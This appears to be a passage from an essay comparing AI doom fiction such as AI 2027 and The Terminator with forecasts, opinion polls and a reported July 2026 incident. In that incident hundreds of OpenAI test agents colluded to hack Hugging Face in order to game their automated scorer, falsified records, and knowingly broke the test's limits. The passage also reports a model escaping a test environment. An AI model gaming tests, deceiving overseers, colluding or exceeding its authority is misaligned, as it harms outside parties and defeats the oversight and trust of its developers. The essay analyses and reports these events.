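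A rough calculation shows how quickly the deadly ending of *AI 2027* becomes unlikely. Each figure is the chance of a step if all the earlier ones have happened. The fourth figure is in the middle of Lifland's range, and the last is close to what he says many of the authors believed when they wrote *AI 2027*. The others are invented for illustration.

| Step in the story | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
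|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up suddenly | 50% | 50% |
| China steals the leading model | 40% | 20% |
| The committee votes to carry on | 60% | 12% |
| The AI has exactly the goals described | 15% | 1.8% |
| It kills nearly everyone | 50% | 0.9% |

Every step seems reasonable, but the whole story has less than a 1 per cent chance of happening. That doesn't refute the writers' main claim or show that the danger is improbable, because the disaster could happen without all the details. Suppose the theft makes no difference to the outcome, and any goals badly at odds with human interests would be enough. If the chance of such goals is 60 per cent, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9 per cent, ten times that of the whole story.

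A plausible plot can also leave too much out. In response to another writer's more optimistic scenario, the AI Futures Project imagined a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 per cent chance. A story made only of likely events would omit all three, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more such shocks, though that would have made the story easy to criticise.

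The project admits most of these weaknesses. In its post on policy, it says it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalizes AI "with 38% probability". Yudkowsky made the same point in his 2007 parody about the crowbar and the titanium sword. The project also warns that describing an event in detail can make it seem more likely to the author. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, reduces that risk by describing five contrasting futures, none of which is the official forecast. Policymakers can test a plan against all five, but a million people seem unlikely to read them for pleasure.

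### Marking the forecast

Forecasts with dates give critics specific claims to dispute. One sceptic bet the *AI 2027* team $100 that AI wouldn't reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Another replied with *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicting that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for the previous year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, averaged over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, but the team thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven of them. The best score on a well-known coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, while the story had predicted 85 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the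 forecast, at an annual rate of about $20 billion against $18 billion.

The authors judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. One that failed was that OpenBrain would lead its rivals by three to nine months. The real gap between the top American companies seemed to be two months at most, as Harms had suspected.

This is a respectable result, and few scenario writers check their work so openly. But it covers the ordinary part of the story, in which AI gets better at coding and companies make more money. Predicting 2025 revenue correctly is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the alignment claims in the same way "until something goes properly wrong".

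The mathematical forecasts published with the story also deserve less weight than their appearance suggests. One critic found that a model of progress would predict human-level AI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The team conceded that it had built that part hastily, and later corrected other faults. Lifland told AXRP that the timing forecasts served mainly to explain the writers' reasoning and led to few changes in the plot, though readers could easily have assumed that the calculations came first.

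The title *AI 2027* also caused trouble, because the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for the breakthrough, but its members' median estimates, the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task has since moved from 2028 to about 2030. The team's next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal rather than a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), so events can't prove it wrong in the same way.

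### Who is persuaded

No one appears to have tested how reading about Sable affects people's beliefs. The nearest evidence comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave about the book at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match before-and-after surveys for 89 of them.

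The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by about six points, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges and the middle answer moved from one range to the next. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher estimate and two gave a lower one.

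The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question again in a room full of worried people. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the study's two authors. The audience was unusually worried even before the talk, when its median answer was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023.

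The Seismic Foundation wants the public to press for AI regulation. Its paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction haven't produced a mass movement, and gives three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, so a message as blunt as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may make them defensive. They underestimate exponential growth, which makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

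To test what might work better, the foundation showed 1,063 Americans short messages, four at a time, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but according to the body of the paper, it was second worst in some and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method only ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that a warning about extinction had no effect.

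These results are compatible with the Harvard results. An hour of argument may raise the estimates of people who chose to hear it, while a sentence about extinction leaves most other people unmoved. Neither study tested stories, which can supply the personal connection that Trippenbach and colleagues say is missing. They cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilised people against a threat of mass death, though they think it succeeded because many viewers remembered the Second World War.

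AI models are also trained on these stories, as Branwen imagined in 2022. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models on text with different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards, and the added documents weren't published novels. The *AI 2027* team published a post on the AI Futures Project blog titled "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy".

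## Real incidents compared with films, 2026

In July 2026, people could compare Skynet with a real incident. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. Over several days, about 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, calls this the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony if a person did it.

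### Skynet Day

OpenAI announced its role in the attack on Tuesday 21 July, and people online began calling 22 July "Skynet Day". The news spread that day, but the attack had taken place over the weekend of 11 July.

Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr of the Associated Press wrote about the name in a story that ABC7 Los Angeles ran on 26 July as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). The website of the Washington radio station WTOP also carried it. The story opens with a joke that James Cameron did warn us, but Kellman and Bahr later write that "the 'Skynet' of the 'Terminator' movies is not at hand". They also doubt that Cameron meant *The Terminator* as a warning, since he got the idea from a fever dream. The full story is more careful than its opening, but many readers will have seen only the headline and the joke.

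Some experts also thought the event was a turning point. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told his colleagues to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?*, which brought the name to Romanian readers, reported that some computer scientists and security specialists were suspicious of OpenAI. But OpenAI's account isn't the only evidence of the break-in, because Hugging Face had disclosed it before knowing whose agents were responsible.

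### Two choices of film

In September, two journalists on *Cineplexity*, NPR's radio conversation about films, named the killer AIs that the news brought to mind. Scott Detrow chose *The Terminator*. He took its lesson to be that an AI given too much power will seize control and come to kill people. Geoff Brumfiel, a science reporter, preferred HAL in *2001* and Ava in *Ex Machina* because these machines had "unintended consequences" despite their creators' best intentions.

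If *The Terminator* is the right comparison, the mistake is handing over control, and the remedy is to keep weapons and other important systems under human control. The mistake comes earlier if HAL is the right comparison, when people build a machine without understanding what its instructions will lead it to do. Keeping such a machine away from missiles might not be enough, since HAL kills with ordinary spaceship equipment.

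HAL is closer to what happened in July. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI had given them no authority over the company.

One of Brumfiel's reasons for choosing *Ex Machina* is less convincing, because Nathan's plans for Ava and his guest, Caleb, are not well intentioned. His better reason was that viewers realise at the end of the film that they never knew what Ava was thinking, and the agents' strange messages had given him the same feeling. The attack's investigators had an advantage over Caleb, since they could read much of the agents' reasoning as text.

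The two choices also overlap more than the conversation suggested. Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2*, means well too. In *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, published a few weeks before the attack, Roberts (2026) read that film as an accusation against makers who fail to foresee the harm they do. Neither journalist expected the plot of *The Terminator* to come true soon. Detrow said he didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos.

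### Skynet and the agents, point by point

The biggest difference is in the machines' motives. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks to avoid being switched off. The best evidence on the agents' motives is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. OpenAI had accidentally set many of the agents impossible tasks, and those agents looked for ways to get a passing mark anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

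This is much closer to the cataloguing machine in the library than to Skynet. Information about the marking is useful to an agent trying to get a good mark, and another company's computers looked like a place to find some. The agents therefore sought information and access, as instrumental convergence predicts, but unlike Skynet, many of them didn't put their own survival or success first. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others, and several of these agents ended their own runs early.

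The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the limits of the test, and they joined in because they thought it would help the group. In that sense they were aware of what they were doing, but this did not require them to be conscious. The Associated Press story describes the older films as being about technology that becomes self-aware, but the investigators' account contains nothing like the moment in *Terminator 2* when Skynet does so.

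The agents were also deceptive, a little like Ava. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but a human investigator would read the same records.

Skynet is a single system, whereas the attack in July came from many programs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The cooperating minds in Harms's *Crystal Society* are a better guide to this than any *Terminator* film.

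The AI agent-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face did far less harm than Skynet, which kills three billion people in the Terminator films. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, the attackers reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public models or datasets.

Skynet's operators try to shut it down almost at once, but the response in July was slower and less dramatic. Hugging Face detected the break-in with an AI system, then used AI agents to sort through more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The commercial models it tried first had safety restrictions that hindered its study of the attack, a problem the heroes of the *Terminator* films never have with their own AI. It switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers.

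TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised tighter limits on internet access, closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning and quicker pauses when an alarm can't be explained. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data.

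These comparisons could make the incident seem less serious than it was. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote afterwards that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating by AI models that was publicly known six months earlier (Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). She was describing how alarming the behaviour was, not giving a probability. She later explained that she expects agents to be able to run secretly inside an AI company within about six months, and that a takeover might grow from there. That scenario has much in common with Sable's story and very little with Skynet's. A reader of her essay described the system more simply, as trying very hard to complete its task. Both descriptions could be right, because an AI system could take power without having power as a goal.

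Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that LessWrong readers would have dismissed a story about the same events as "too on the nose" and its humans as "too blind and stupid". His remark complements Yudkowsky's argument about fictional evidence. Writers have to keep their plots believable, so fiction may leave out mistakes that real companies make.

### What Cameron has said

Cameron made his best-known remark on the subject in July 2023, when the Canadian broadcaster CTV asked him about AI. "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen," he said. BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* describes this as a joke before a more serious answer. He then said the greatest danger was the use of AI in weapons. He expected an arms race in which each side builds such systems because the other will, and computers fight too fast for anyone to intervene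 or calm things down. He also said that companies teach AI greed when they build it for profit and paranoia when they build it for defence.

In a 2024 video, James Cameron said that "the Skynet problem" was "an actual thing". In September 2026, Canal 26's *James Cameron, director de Terminator* (2026) reported that he had warned about AI again, but it quoted his CTV interview from three years earlier. A reader in Argentina could easily have taken the quotes as his response to that summer's events. They fit those events poorly, because the agents were taking a company's test and had nothing to do with an army.

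Cameron has been more modest about predicting the future when discussing the new *Terminator* film he is writing. He told CNN that he had made little progress because he didn't know what to say "that won't be overtaken by real events" (Fandom Pulse's *James Cameron Explains Why He's Struggling To Write A New 'Terminator' Movie*). According to the Chinese report 动点科技's *卡梅隆全身心回归《终结者 7》* (2026), he has said he can no longer foresee the future as he did in 1984, because nobody knows what the world will look like in a year or two. RadarOnline's *Hasta La Vista, Baby! Radar Reveals the Secrets Behind 'Terminator 2'* (2026) quotes him as wanting a broader story about a time war and superintelligence, without Schwarzenegger.

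### Machines that obey and are wrong

Skynet is a poor guide to systems that people trust but that make errors, because it disobeys its makers and is very good at its job. Someone who learned about dangerous AI from the films may look for signs of rebellion and overlook a program that follows instructions but gives the wrong answer.

The Associated Press story describes Lavender, a system Israel's military uses to rank people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, according to an intelligence officer who used it. One Reddit user wrote that Skynet was here and had a pleasant name. But Lavender could cause a wrongful death without turning on anyone, if it gave a civilian a high score and a hurried officer accepted it. The Israeli military says its analysts check targets independently with senior officers. The risk therefore depends on how thorough those checks are and how often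 the scores are wrong, and comparing the system to Skynet doesn't help to establish either.

Attacks directed by people may be neglected too. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, describes how an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic-violence victims. This attack was probably far more harmful than the one on Hugging Face, but it received much less attention.

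The essay gives "Sci-fi is happening" as one obvious reason why the July attack drew wide attention. But in April Anthropic had reported that its model Mythos Preview had escaped a test environment and posted on public websites without being told to. This was just as much like science fiction, but hardly anyone noticed because the account was deep inside a 244-page document. Digital Spirits therefore suggests that the companies' own emphasis on the July incidents mattered more. The attack on Hugging Face also had an outside victim and involved a previously unknown security flaw. Its resemblance to a film may also have helped.

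### The films of 2025 and 2026

Hollywood had released several films about hostile AI in the eighteen months before the attack. The AI most like Skynet was the Entity in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (May 2025), which takes over the nuclear missiles of one country after another and looks for a safe place to survive the war. The American president's advisers urge her to strike first, so the film is also about what frightened governments might do.

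In *M3GAN 2.0* (June 2025), the danger is a military robot built from stolen plans for the first film's killer doll. In *Tron: Ares* (October 2025), one artificial soldier disobeys its maker and becomes the hero, while another follows an order to obtain a piece of code so single-mindedly that it kills their maker's mother when she gets in the way. In *Companion* (January 2025), a man alters his robot girlfriend's settings so that she will kill someone for him, so she is closer to a weapon that works as designed.

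*Mercy* (January 2026) comes closest to showing the danger of trusting a system that is wrong. An AI judge gives a detective 90 minutes to prove he didn't murder his wife, and will have him executed if he fails. In the comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (February 2026), a man from the future recruits customers at a diner to stop a rogue AI.

Neither the Associated Press nor NPR mentioned any of these six films in their coverage of the July attack. They cited *The Terminator*, *2001*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*, even though *The Final Reckoning*, which is about an AI that seizes nuclear weapons, had taken almost $600 million only a year earlier. The journalists probably chose films that everyone would recognise, as General Selva did in 2016. A new film may take years to become useful shorthand, if it ever does.

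### Polls before and after July

Fear of AI was common in the polls that followed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Common Dreams reported Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 September, under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The breakdown in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) is less dramatic, with 17 per cent thinking AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent seeing a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.

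Americans still worried more about people misusing AI than about machines rebelling as they do in *The Terminator*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most feared AI would harm people by acting on its own, but even more feared people would use it to harm others. Quinnipiac found the same order.

None of these polls can show how the July attack affected opinion, let alone separate its effect from that of films. They were conducted two months later, just after AI company insiders had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Their questions also differed.

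YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares only two dates, three years apart. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same events and had access to the same films, so neither the events nor the films explain the gap by themselves. People's politics must affect which warnings they hear or believe.

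Asking the same people the same question in June and August would have better isolated the effect of the summer's news. Even then, that effect would have been hard to separate from the influence of the films, because reporters compared the attack to Skynet. A researcher could measure what the comparison added by giving people the same report of the attack, with the references to *The Terminator* removed for half of them.
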